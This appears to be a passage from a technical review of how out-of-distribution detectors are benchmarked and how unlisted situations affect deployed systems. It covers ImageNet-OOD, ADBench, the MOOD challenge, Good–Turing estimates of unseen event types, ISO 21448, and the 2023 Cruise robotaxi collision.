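In *Mysteries of the Deep*, Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) average CLIP's confidence over several layers of the network instead of using only the last. They choose the combination of layers whose scores on known images are most concentrated. This assumes that more concentrated scores detect unknowns better, which isn't always true, since a score that gave every input the same value would be perfectly concentrated and detect nothing. With ImageNet as the known data, the method worked well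 on average. For one version of CLIP, the FPR95 over four sets of unknowns fell from 42.3% to 30.7%. On textures it fell from 57.3% to 25.5%, but on SUN, a collection of scenes, it rose from 37.4% to 45.6%. The layers were the same in both cases, and nothing in the ImageNet images used to choose them indicated that scenes would become harder to detect.

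## Large comparisons and the choice of test unknowns

Averaging CLIP's layers improved detection of textures and worsened detection of scenes, so how good the method looks depends on the mix of textures and scenes in the benchmark. Every comparison of detectors has this problem, because whoever builds a benchmark must choose some unknowns to test, and the ranking holds for the unknowns they chose.

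In *ImageNet-OOD*, for example, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) tested nine detectors on 13 networks trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. (The first author is William Yang, not the Yang of the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*.) Two of their test sets contain photographs of things outside those classes. OpenImage-O comes from a different source, and ImageNet-OOD comes from the larger collection to which the 1,000 classes belong. The table gives the AUROC of two detectors. ASH-B discards most of a network's internal signals for an image and evens out the rest. Max-Cosine measures how closely an image's features point in the direction of a known class.

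| Detector | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASH-B | 90.1% | 79.5% | 84.8% |
| Max-Cosine | 85.8% | 80.7% | 83.3% |

Replacing the first test set with the second reverses the ranking. The average favours ASH-B, but only because it gives both sets equal weight. If a share $w_i$ of the unknowns comes from the distribution $P_i$, then

$$\text{AUROC}\Big(\sum_i w_i P_i\Big)=\sum_i w_i\,\text{AUROC}(P_i),$$

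because a random unknown comes from $P_i$ with probability $w_i$. An average over test sets is therefore the AUROC in a world where each set is an equally common source of unknowns. In this example, ASH-B is better if more than about 22% of the unknowns come from OpenImage-O, and otherwise Max-Cosine is.

### Tuning on one kind of unknown and testing on another

A benchmark can also overstate a detector's performance if the developer has already used the benchmark's unknowns during development. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019) measured this effect in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*. They used OD-test, the three-dataset scheme that Amii presents, in which the outliers for development and for the final test come from different datasets. For example, a road detector might be tuned with furniture as the outliers and then tested with animals.

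The researchers ran each method on 308 such triplets, built from seven image collections and random noise. They compared the results with 46 ordinary tests that used the same outliers for development and testing. Half the test images were known, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

A network trained to separate the known images from the development outliers was almost perfect when the test outliers came from the same dataset as the development outliers, but its accuracy fell to 68% when they came from a third dataset. In general, the methods that could adapt most to the development outliers lost the most accuracy. ODIN, which adjusts the softmax score and has only a few settings, did best on larger images, but no method averaged more than 78% accuracy on them.

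Some of the loss may come from the threshold. A threshold that separates road scenes from furniture may be wrong for animals, even if the detector gives animals higher anomaly scores than road scenes. AUROC does not measure this kind of failure, but a developer has to choose a threshold before deployment.

Shafaei and colleagues advise developers to collect the most varied outliers they can and to prefer methods less likely to overfit to them. That advice is based on only a few datasets, mostly of small images, but the large gap between the two kinds of test is hard to dismiss.

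### New objects or new appearances

A photograph of a new object often differs from the training images in other ways, such as its lighting or source. Yang and colleagues built ImageNet-OOD to reduce these differences. They began with the classes in ImageNet's parent collection and removed any that might overlap with a known class. For example, they dropped "frozen dessert" because ice cream is a known class, and "viola" because people labelling photographs confuse violas with violins. After 26 hours of manual selection and checking, they had 31,807 images from 637 classes.

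They also removed every class of living thing, because the category labels for organisms overlap. One of the most careful tests of new objects therefore has no animal classes, and a developer who used it to choose a detector for use on roads would learn nothing directly about how the detector handles cows.

On OpenImage-O, three newer detectors beat the softmax score by 3.3, 4.3 and 5.5 points of AUROC. On ImageNet-OOD, the first beat it by 0.7 points, the second matched it, and the third was 0.3 points worse. Much of their apparent progress therefore seems to have come from detecting differences in appearance.

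Other tests support this. When the researchers counted sketches of known objects as known and ImageNet-OOD images as unknown, the softmax score had an AUROC of 46% and a score based on nearest neighbours had 26%. Both figures are below 50%, which means the scores usually rated a sketch of a known object as less familiar than a photograph of an unknown one. The detector ReAct rated a photograph of an ostrich, a known class, as more familiar than 99% of the ImageNet-OOD images. After the researchers zoomed in on the ostrich, that figure fell to 61%, although the classifier still identified it correctly with 98% confidence.

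The researchers also applied detectors to five networks with random weights. Because these networks were untrained, the detectors had no learned basis for treating one input as more familiar than another. They still tended to flag blurred images and accept noisy ones, while their results on ImageNet-OOD stayed close to chance. Some of the response to appearance must therefore come from the structure of the network and the score rather than from training.

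Whether a detector should flag known objects whose appearance has changed depends on the application. *OpenOOD v1.5*, which reports results for nearly 40 methods on ImageNet, includes "full-spectrum" tests that treat such objects as ID, so a detector that flags them scores lower. Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMIBOOD*, argue that detectors should flag such changes in medicine. Hospitals often lack the data to train a model that copes with a new scanner, so a detector that flags the new scanner's images is useful. *OpenMIBOOD* therefore tests separately whether detectors can distinguish ordinary inputs from inputs of known classes that look different.

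The best-scoring detector, MDSEns, combines Mahalanobis distances from many layers of a network, including early layers that respond to edges and colours. It almost perfectly separated the known cells from another cell type from a different species, scanner and institution. It did much worse when the other cell type came from the same species, scanner and institution as the known cells. A hospital could therefore use it to detect images from new equipment, but it would be unreliable for detecting a new disease.

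MDSEns had an average AUROC of 96.1% on near-OOD images, but Gutbrod and colleagues mark the result as potentially misleading. The method uses OOD examples to set the weights of its layers, and the researchers took these examples from the same near-OOD datasets as the test images. OD-test was designed to avoid tuning and testing on the same OOD datasets.

### A description against a sample

*ADBench* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2022) is the most direct comparison between describing unknowns and sampling them. It tested 30 methods on 57 datasets, mostly tables of numbers from fields such as medicine and finance. Fourteen methods used no labels and relied only on the assumptions about anomalies built into their formulas. The other 16 could also learn from labelled anomalies.

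No unlabelled method was statistically better than the rest across all the datasets. Because real datasets mix different kinds of anomaly, the researchers also removed the real anomalies and generated four kinds separately:

- Local anomalies are unusual for their immediate neighbourhood. The researchers fitted a set of bell curves to the normal data and widened each one.
- Global anomalies are spread evenly over a range slightly wider than that of the normal data.
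- Dependency anomalies have ordinary individual values but lack the usual relationships between them, like a height and a weight taken from different people.
- Clustered anomalies lie far from the normal data but close to each other.

Among methods that use no labels, the local outlier factor (LOF) was the best at detecting local anomalies. It compares how crowded the area around a point is with how crowded the areas around its neighbours are. Suppose a machine's temperature varies by 0.1 degrees when idle and by 5 degrees when working. A reading one degree away from the idle temperature is a local anomaly. LOF flags it because the gap is large compared with the gaps between idle readings, even though it would be ordinary among working readings.

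| Kind of anomaly | Best method without labels | Methods that used labels |
|---|---|---|
| Local | LOF | One overtook LOF, but only with over half the anomalies labelled |
| Global | Distance to nearest neighbours | Most did worse |
| Dependency | Distance to nearest neighbours | Most did worse |
| Clustered | One-class SVM (a boundary around the normal data) | Did better, even with few labels |

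On local anomalies, every other method that used labels did worse than LOF at every level of labelling. Han and colleagues suggest that local anomalies differ so much that little can be learned about the rest from a few examples. Clustered anomalies are alike, so a few examples represent them well. A short description of the anomalies can therefore be more useful than a large sample when they share a property but not a location.

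However, the comparison gave both sides an advantage they would lack in practice. The researchers identified LOF as the best method only after testing all 14 on anomalies of a known kind. LOF did badly on clustered anomalies, so a developer who chose it expecting local ones would have had a poor detector if clustered ones appeared. The labelled examples came from the same source as the test anomalies, which made them far more representative than a collection of past incidents would be.

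Methods that used labels had the same advantage on the 57 original datasets, where they usually outperformed methods that didn't. Most of the methods designed to use a few labels beat the best unlabelled method when only 1% of the training anomalies had labels. Most ordinary classifiers needed 10% to do so. Neither set of results includes a kind of anomaly that was missing from the labelled sample and also violated the unlabelled method's assumption.

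In a further experiment, the researchers copied the anomalies until each appeared six times. The performance of the unlabelled methods fell by a median of 16%, while that of the methods that use labels barely changed. Many unlabelled methods assume that anomalies are rare, which is false when the same fault repeats.

### When the network changes too

Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, measured how much of the variation in results comes from the unknowns and how much from the detector and the network. They took 56 networks with the same design, ResNet-50, trained in different ways on ImageNet. They tested 21 detectors on each network, using eight datasets in four categories: near, far, extreme (handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing) and synthetic (artificial images that imitate problems such as sensor failures).

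They used an analysis of variance to divide the differences in AUROC by source. Suppose detector A scores 90% on one network and 70% on another, while detector B scores 75% and 85%. Both detectors average 80%, so the choice of detector alone explains none of the variance. The first network averages 82.5% and the second 77.5%, which explains 10% of the variance. The other 90% comes from the pairing of detector and network, because each detector does better on a different network. The real results follow.

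| Source of the differences | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Category of unknown | 34.2% |
| Pairing of network and detector | 21.1% |
| Pairing of network, detector and category | 8.7% |
| Network alone, detector alone, and the pairing of each with category | about 25% |
| Unexplained | 10.6% |

The category of unknown mattered most, and the pairing of network and detector mattered much more than either did alone. These shares also depend on which unknowns are chosen. When the researchers left out the near-OOD category, on which all the detectors struggled, the pairing's share rose to 33.4%.

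SCALE, the detector with the best average rank, placed only about fifth out of 21 on a typical network. Many detectors performed best or nearly best on the conventionally trained network that researchers usually use to develop them. Krumpl and colleagues think these detectors depend on patterns in the network's internal signals that newer training methods change. GRAM, which uses statistics from many layers, was less sensitive to the training method.

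The average AUROC rose with classification accuracy up to 76%, the accuracy of the conventional network, then declined slightly. This need not contradict the earlier finding that more accurate networks detect ImageNet-OOD better, because that finding came from a comparison of many designs.

In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) tried to predict which of 22 scores would suit a given network. They used CLIP to measure how far each set of unknowns lay from the known data, and sorted the sets into near, middle and far. On convolutional networks, the energy score and the largest raw output did best on near unknowns, while scores based on the geometry of the features did best on far ones. Different scores did best on vision transformers.

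The ranking of the scores also depended on how many groups the researchers sorted the unknowns into. With CIFAR-100 as the known data and a vision transformer as the network, eight scores tied for first on far unknowns when there were two groups. With three groups, one score led on the middle group and two others led on the far group.

Their predictor measures how tightly a network groups its known classes and returns a shortlist of about eight scores. The researchers trained it on one type of convolutional network and used it to make predictions for another. They judged each shortlist by its best member, which a developer would still have to identify. The shortlist came 55% to 80% closer to the best possible choice than the best single score did. A random list of the same length is a fairer comparison, because a long list is likely to contain a good score. Compared with random lists, the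 improvement was 36% on near and middle unknowns and 65% on far ones. On 47 ImageNet networks, random lists did about as well as the predictor's shortlists.

This is still useful, because the predictor needs no unknowns for the new network. But it learned from tests on a particular collection of OOD datasets, so its predictions about which scores work may not hold for other unknowns.

The rankings change even more when the images show a different kind of subject. Gutbrod and colleagues tested 24 detectors on cells in stained tissue, instruments in videos of gallbladder surgery, and brain scans. SCALE, which led the ResNet-50 comparison, averaged an AUROC of only 60% on near-OOD medical images. ViM, which combines features with raw outputs, averaged 81%, but its results ranged from 63% on cells to 98% on brain scans.

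The results on the surgical videos also contradict the usual expectation that far-OOD inputs are easier to detect. ViM had an AUROC of 81% on instruments from other operations but only 55% on images of bowel polyps and eye surgery. Scores based on the classifier's outputs failed when the classifier mistook robotic instruments from operations on pigs for graspers with an average confidence of 94%, compared with 79% for its grasper predictions on known images. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that medical images vary less than everyday photographs and so form more compact groups in feature space, but they leave the explanation to future research.

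### Contests with hidden anomalies

Since 2020, the Medical Out-of-Distribution Analysis Challenge (MOOD) has kept its test anomalies secret, so entrants cannot tune their detectors to them. *MOOD 2020* (Zimmerer, Full and colleagues, 2022) describes the first contest. Entrants received 800 brain scans and 550 abdominal scans with no apparent abnormalities, and submitted programs that the organisers ran on hidden scans. Before the contest closed, entrants saw results only for a few toy cases, such as a scan with a sphere of random brightness inserted.

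The organisers kept even the types of anomaly secret, because entrants who knew them could have trained on examples. The hidden scans included a few rare medical conditions, but most anomalies were artificial. The organisers added tumours to healthy scans, inserted ordinary pictures, left out slices, and blurred or distorted images. Performance varied so much between anomalies that the organisers found it hard to recommend any entry for clinical use.

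An entry's rank correlated strongly with its performance on the toy cases. This may be because even crude stand-ins can predict performance on unknown anomalies, or because many of the hidden anomalies were, like the sphere, foreign objects in an otherwise normal scan.

The winners made a similar assumption. *Limitations of Out-of-Distribution Detection in 3D Medical Image Segmentation* (Vasiliuk, Frolova and colleagues, 2023) reports that the 2021 winner used a cut-and-paste method, which copies part of a scan, pastes it where it does not belong, and trains a network to mark the pasted region. The team that won both parts of the 2022 contest also trained on invented anomalies, as it explains in *Achieving state-of-the-art performance in the Medical Out-of-Distribution (MOOD) challenge* (2023). Methods that learn to reconstruct normal scans and flag poor reconstructions did substantially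 worse that year.

These results are good evidence for describing the unknowns, since the entrants had to choose their descriptions without seeing the test. But a method that used no invented anomalies came second in the 2022 track for whole scans. It counts how often each level of brightness occurs in a scan and compares the counts with those from known scans. *Solving Sample-Level Out-of-Distribution Detection on 3D Medical Images* (2022), which presents this method, also reports that a rebuilt version of the winning method had an AUROC of only 56% on CT scans when tested on other kinds of change. The paper argues that MOOD consists mainly of synthetic anomalies made with known types of transformation, which would suit a detector trained on similar ones. The 56% figure needs some caution because it comes from a rival team's own version of the winning method.

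The success of Vasiliuk and colleagues' own method also depended on the test. They tried it on unknowns that included scans from other machines, patients with other diseases and different parts of the body. Its average FPR95 was 25%, compared with 31% for the best of six more complex methods. Many of these changes alter the overall brightness of a scan, which the method measures, but a small tumour might hardly affect brightness.

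Keeping the test secret prevents entrants from fitting their detectors to it, but the organisers still have to collect or invent the anomalies. For the 2024 contest, they planned to renew the synthetic ones. Their proposal, *Medical Out-of-Distribution Analysis Challenge 2024*, describes the performance of current methods as "not medically relevant" despite improvements in earlier years.

### What an average can support

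An average over test sets measures a detector's performance on one particular mixture of those sets. If one detector beats another on every set, the evidence is stronger, because it would also win on any other mixture. To extend either result to unknowns outside the benchmark, we have to assume something about how the test sets relate to those unknowns.

The most generous assumption is that the test sets are a random sample of all the kinds of unknown input that a detector will receive. If detector A beats detector B on a share $q$ of those kinds, it wins on all $k$ test sets with probability $q^k$. With eight test sets and a $q$ of 69%, this probability is about 5%, so winning on all eight gives 95% confidence only that A is better on at least 69% of kinds. To raise that share to 95%, A would have to win on all of 59 test sets.

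Researchers don't choose test sets at random. House numbers, textures and the scenes in Places appear in one comparison after another, and researchers developing a new detector usually know how the older ones did on them. Adding more datasets of the same sort would make the average more precise but not more representative of unknown inputs.

Benchmarks are better at disproving general claims, since one test set can be enough. General claims for outlier exposure failed this way when Wang and colleagues moved to larger datasets, as did those for the features that Li and colleagues chose for one set of unknowns. A developer with a particular use in mind can learn more from the separate results than from the average. For a laboratory that examines cells, ViM's 63% on cells is a better guide than its 81% average over three kinds of medical image, although the 63% is itself an average over several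 sets of unknown cells.

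## What deployed systems show about unlisted situations

Deployed systems have to handle unknowns that benchmark makers did not include. Automated driving is a good example because its safety engineers try to list hazards in advance and some of their failures are on public record.

### Known and unknown scenarios

The international standard ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers cases where a car's design falls short even though nothing has broken, for example because the software can't recognise a cow. The standard classifies each driving scenario as known or unknown to the developer, and as hazardous or not (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, 2024). A scenario is hazardous if it makes the car behave dangerously, so the same encounter with a cow can be hazardous for one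 car and harmless for another.

The developer tests the known scenarios and changes the system until their risk is acceptable. The developer also searches for unknown hazardous scenarios, for example by varying scenario details systematically or at random. If the search turns up a cow, it becomes a known hazard, and the developer can retrain the software or restrict where the car may drive. A restriction can also remove hazards that nobody has thought of, since a car confined to city centres will rarely meet farm animals of any kind.

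No search can show that the unknown hazardous group is empty. The standard therefore calls for statistical evidence that the remaining risk is low enough, and *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) counts 16 methods that the standard suggests for judging that risk. The number of undiscovered hazardous scenarios is a poor measure of risk. A hundred hazards that each occur once in ten million kilometres together cause trouble once in 100,000 kilometres, while a single hazard that occurs once in 10,000 kilometres causes trouble ten times as often.

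### What a detector can add to a safety case

A scenario unknown in the ISO sense is not necessarily OOD for the model. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, illustrate the difference with a detector of European traffic signs. A Chinese sign is outside the conditions the car was designed for, while a rare European sign is within them. An engineer could easily list the rare sign, but the model may not have learned it from the few training images available.

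In their review, Hodge and colleagues find a use for detectors at each stage of development. When engineers write the specification, they can set a required error rate for the detector. While they prepare the data, a detector can reveal gaps and wrong labels. During testing, it can find regions where the model is unreliable, and its results can be part of the release criteria. On the road, a flag can alert a person, trigger a cautious fallback or prompt retraining.

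The results can then serve as evidence in a safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough to use. This evidence is limited because, as the definition of FPR95 showed, a required rate of missed detections has no definite meaning until somebody specifies the test unknowns. Hodge and colleagues also criticise researchers who treat "OOD" as meaning "unsafe". A black ceiling may be unfamiliar to a robot trained in buildings with white ceilings, but it doesn't affect whether the robot will hit a chair. They report that little work has verified these detectors in safety-critical settings, and that very few papers state how long a detector takes to run. Their review therefore shows where a detector could fit, but provides little evidence of how well detectors perform in the field.

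### Estimating the share of unseen types

A developer can estimate how often new types of event will turn up without naming any of them. Suppose a fleet has recorded 10,000 events and engineers have sorted them into types. Take out one event and check whether its type occurs among the other 9,999. If it does not, the event would have been new to someone who had seen only the others. This happens only for types that occur exactly once. If there are 120 of those, the chance that the next event is of a new type is about

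$$\frac{n_1}{n} = \frac{120}{10{,}000} = 1.2\%,$$

where $n_1$ is the number of types seen once and $n$ is the number of events. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which *STADS* (2018) traces to Alan Turing's wartime work on the Enigma codes.

*Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (Chatterjee, Diaconis and Holmes, 2025) proves an upper limit on the estimate's average error that holds however many types there are and however common each one is. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case mean squared error at about $0.61/n$ for $n$ events, which means a typical error of about 0.8 percentage points for 10,000 events. In that worst case, a large share of all events are of unseen types, so the error is probably much smaller when only 120 types have been seen once.

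The same reasoning applies to types seen exactly once. The chance that the next event belongs to one of them is $2n_2/n$, where $n_2$ is the number of types seen twice. If $n_2$ is 50, the chance is 1%. Including types never seen before, about 2.2% of future events will be of a type with at most one recorded example.

These figures help a developer estimate how many events a detector will miss. Suppose the fleet records 10,000 events a day, and 1.2% of them are of new types. A detector that flags 99% of those will miss about one a day. Whether that is acceptable depends on what a missed event can lead to.

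The unseen 1.2% must also consist of many rare types. A type that made up 0.03% of events would have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 10,000 events, so at least 40 or so types probably share the 1.2%. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) studies how frequent the most common unseen type could still be, to help decide when to stop collecting data.

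If 1,200 equally rare types share the 1.2%, finding and fixing 100 of them lowers it only to 1.1%. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns of this problem in the ISO approach. When rare triggering events have a heavy tail, meaning that very many rare types together make up a substantial share, a developer may not be able to afford to find enough of them.

### When conditions change

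The Good–Turing estimate assumes that every event is an independent draw from the same unchanging source. Software testers can arrange this with a fuzzer, a program that feeds generated inputs to another program to provoke errors, by keeping its settings fixed. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points out that if no error has appeared so far, the estimate is an upper bound on the chance that the next input exposes one. An error would be something new, so it can't be more likely than novelty of any kind.

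Road conditions change, which can make the estimate wrong. Suppose all 10,000 events come from summer, and 30% of January's events are of types that involve snow or ice. At least 30% of January's events will then be new, but the estimate made in summer is still 1.2%. No one could have detected the error from the summer counts. Moving to another city would cause the same problem.

Events that are not independent can also make the estimate too low. If forty cars in the fleet pass the same fallen tree, the tree is recorded as a type seen forty times, although it was a single occurrence, so it is left out of the 120 types seen once.

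The count also depends on recognising new types as new. If the event-sorting software labels a deer as a pedestrian, the deer adds nothing to $n_1$. Good–Turing therefore can't replace a detector or a human reviewer, because its counts come from one of them.

### When the definition of a type changes

The estimate is 100% if engineers define types so narrowly that each of the 10,000 events is its own type, and 0% if they put every event under "driving". Both figures are correct for their definitions. Merging types can never raise the estimate, because any merged type that occurs once must include a type that already occurred once.

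Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, measured this effect with recordings from wearable sensors. They estimated the share of events that belong to types with fewer than a chosen number of examples. The data contained 14 types when types were defined only by activity, such as walking. Adding the tilt of the sensor made 44, and adding the intensity of movement made 78. The poorly covered share rose with each refinement, although the recordings stayed the same.

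Pal and colleagues also found that about 95% of events belonged to types with fewer than five examples, both in finely divided sensor data and in 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code. They take this agreement as evidence of a general property of deployed systems. The evidence is weak because they chose how finely to divide the data in both cases, and broader diagnosis codes would have given a lower figure for the hospital.

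*Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) measures coverage of driving scenarios as the number of scenario classes observed divided by the number the classifier defines. If the classifier has no class for scenarios with cows, a test fleet can reach 100% coverage without anyone having considered them.

Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, use a neural network to form categories from recorded motorway traffic. They then calculate how many recordings are needed to see every category at least once, with a chosen level of confidence. To allow for unknown scenarios, they add one hypothetical category with an assumed frequency. If that frequency is one in 10,000, about 30,000 recordings give a 95% chance of seeing the category. More categories describe the traffic more finely but generally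 require more data. The network's inputs are the positions and speeds of vehicles, so a cow on the road would not appear in them.

### The San Francisco collision

On October 2, 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet, seriously injuring her. Cruise's filing to a California regulator (Cruise, 2024) contains a law firm's investigation and a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the two into a single timeline.

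A human driver in the next lane hit the pedestrian first. The impact threw her into the Cruise car's lane, about 21 feet in front of it and 0.78 seconds before it reached her. By then the software was recognising her only intermittently. It still detected something in the road ahead, and it sent a brake command a quarter of a second before impact. The car had slowed only from 19.1 to 18.6 miles per hour when it hit her. It stopped, then less than a tenth of a second later moved off again to pull over, with the pedestrian underneath.

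The first part comes closest to an unlisted situation. According to Koopman, staff at Cruise described tracking a pedestrian through such an impact as an "insane hypothetical". The combination was unusual, but each element was familiar, since any list of hazards includes a person in a crossing, a crash in the next lane and someone suddenly in the car's path. Whether the situation counts as unlisted depends on how finely the engineers divided situations into types.

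One way to decide is to ask whether the correct response to a listed type would have been good enough. For a person suddenly in the car's path, that response is to brake at once. Koopman reads Exponent's figures as showing that immediate braking would have avoided the impact, even allowing for delay in the brakes. Exponent is more cautious in its own summary, stating that the collision may not have been avoidable. At 18.4 miles per hour, firm braking at 0.8 g stops a car in about 14 feet, so Koopman's reading is plausible if the brakes took hold within about a quarter of a second. The software did not consider that the other car and the pedestrian might collide, even though nearly five seconds before the impact it had predicted paths for them that were consistent with a collision.

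The dragging is a clearer case of a listed situation handled badly. The designers had planned for collisions and given the car two main responses, stopping and staying still, or pulling over. Exponent found that the software selected the wrong response because it misclassified a frontal impact as a side impact. Just before contact, the sensors used to locate the impact detected only the pedestrian's raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. Because of a labelling error in its map, the car also failed to recognise that it was already in an acceptable place to stop.

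An OOD detector would have changed nothing unless the designers had tied it to a different response, such as staying still until a person had checked, which Koopman recommends. The car already had a rule that covered unknown objects without naming them, since it treated any unclassified object it hit as it would a pedestrian. Exponent therefore concluded that the failure to classify the woman consistently played no part in the decision to pull over. Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds, but it was already moving.

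In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. According to the recall notice, quoted by the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, the fault could occur after a collision with a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground". Perhaps nobody had listed this specific type of pedestrian collision, but it would not need to be listed for a car that stays still after hitting anyone.

### Failures with familiar things

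Other Cruise recalls involved situations that any list would include. In April 2023, Cruise recalled software in 300 vehicles (NHTSA, 2023) because it could mispredict how articulated vehicles such as buses and tractor-trailers move (*Ads software error may cause crash*, 2023). An earlier recall covered 80 vehicles that could misjudge another vehicle's path while turning left across traffic (*Software may cause improper ads response*, 2022).

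City buses and left turns are everyday events, so even a perfect OOD detector should accept them as ID and would not have prevented these failures. Preventing them requires better prediction and more testing of known scenarios, which ISO 21448 treats separately from the search for unknown ones.

We can't use these recalls to estimate what share of all failures involve known situations. The recalls come from one company, and a regulator can more easily describe a fault in handling buses than a fault in handling something that has no name.

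### What the records leave out

Incident reports can also be incomplete. The reports Cruise sent to NHTSA one day and ten days after the collision did not mention the dragging, which appeared only in the 30-day report. The later investigation is far more detailed, but Cruise commissioned it and the published version is heavily redacted. Koopman advises readers to assume it presents the company as favourably as possible.

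Even complete and honest crash reports would leave out most of what we need to judge a detector. Suppose two fleets each meet 1,000 unknowns. The first fleet's detector flags 900, and the cars stop safely. Of the 100 it misses, five lead to crashes and the rest pass without harm. The second fleet's detector flags only 100, but again only five of the 900 it misses lead to crashes. The public record would show five crashes for each fleet, all involving unknowns that the detector missed. Nobody could tell from it that the first detector catches 90% of unknowns and the second 10%.

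The operator's own records may also miss unlisted situations. ISO 21448 requires a plan for monitoring cars after release. According to Reichenbächer and colleagues, on-board recorders can capture scenarios in which an emergency system reacts, a driver unexpectedly takes over or the car brings itself to a safe stop. If a car mistakes a cow for a pedestrian and happens to drive past it safely, none of these events occurs and the recorder may save nothing.

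To find such misses, somebody has to review a random sample of drives, including the uneventful ones. The same review could supply the counts for the Good–Turing estimate. It would take a lot of work, because if one event in 1,000 is an unknown, reviewers must check about 100,000 events to find 100 unknowns, and they have to recognise each one.
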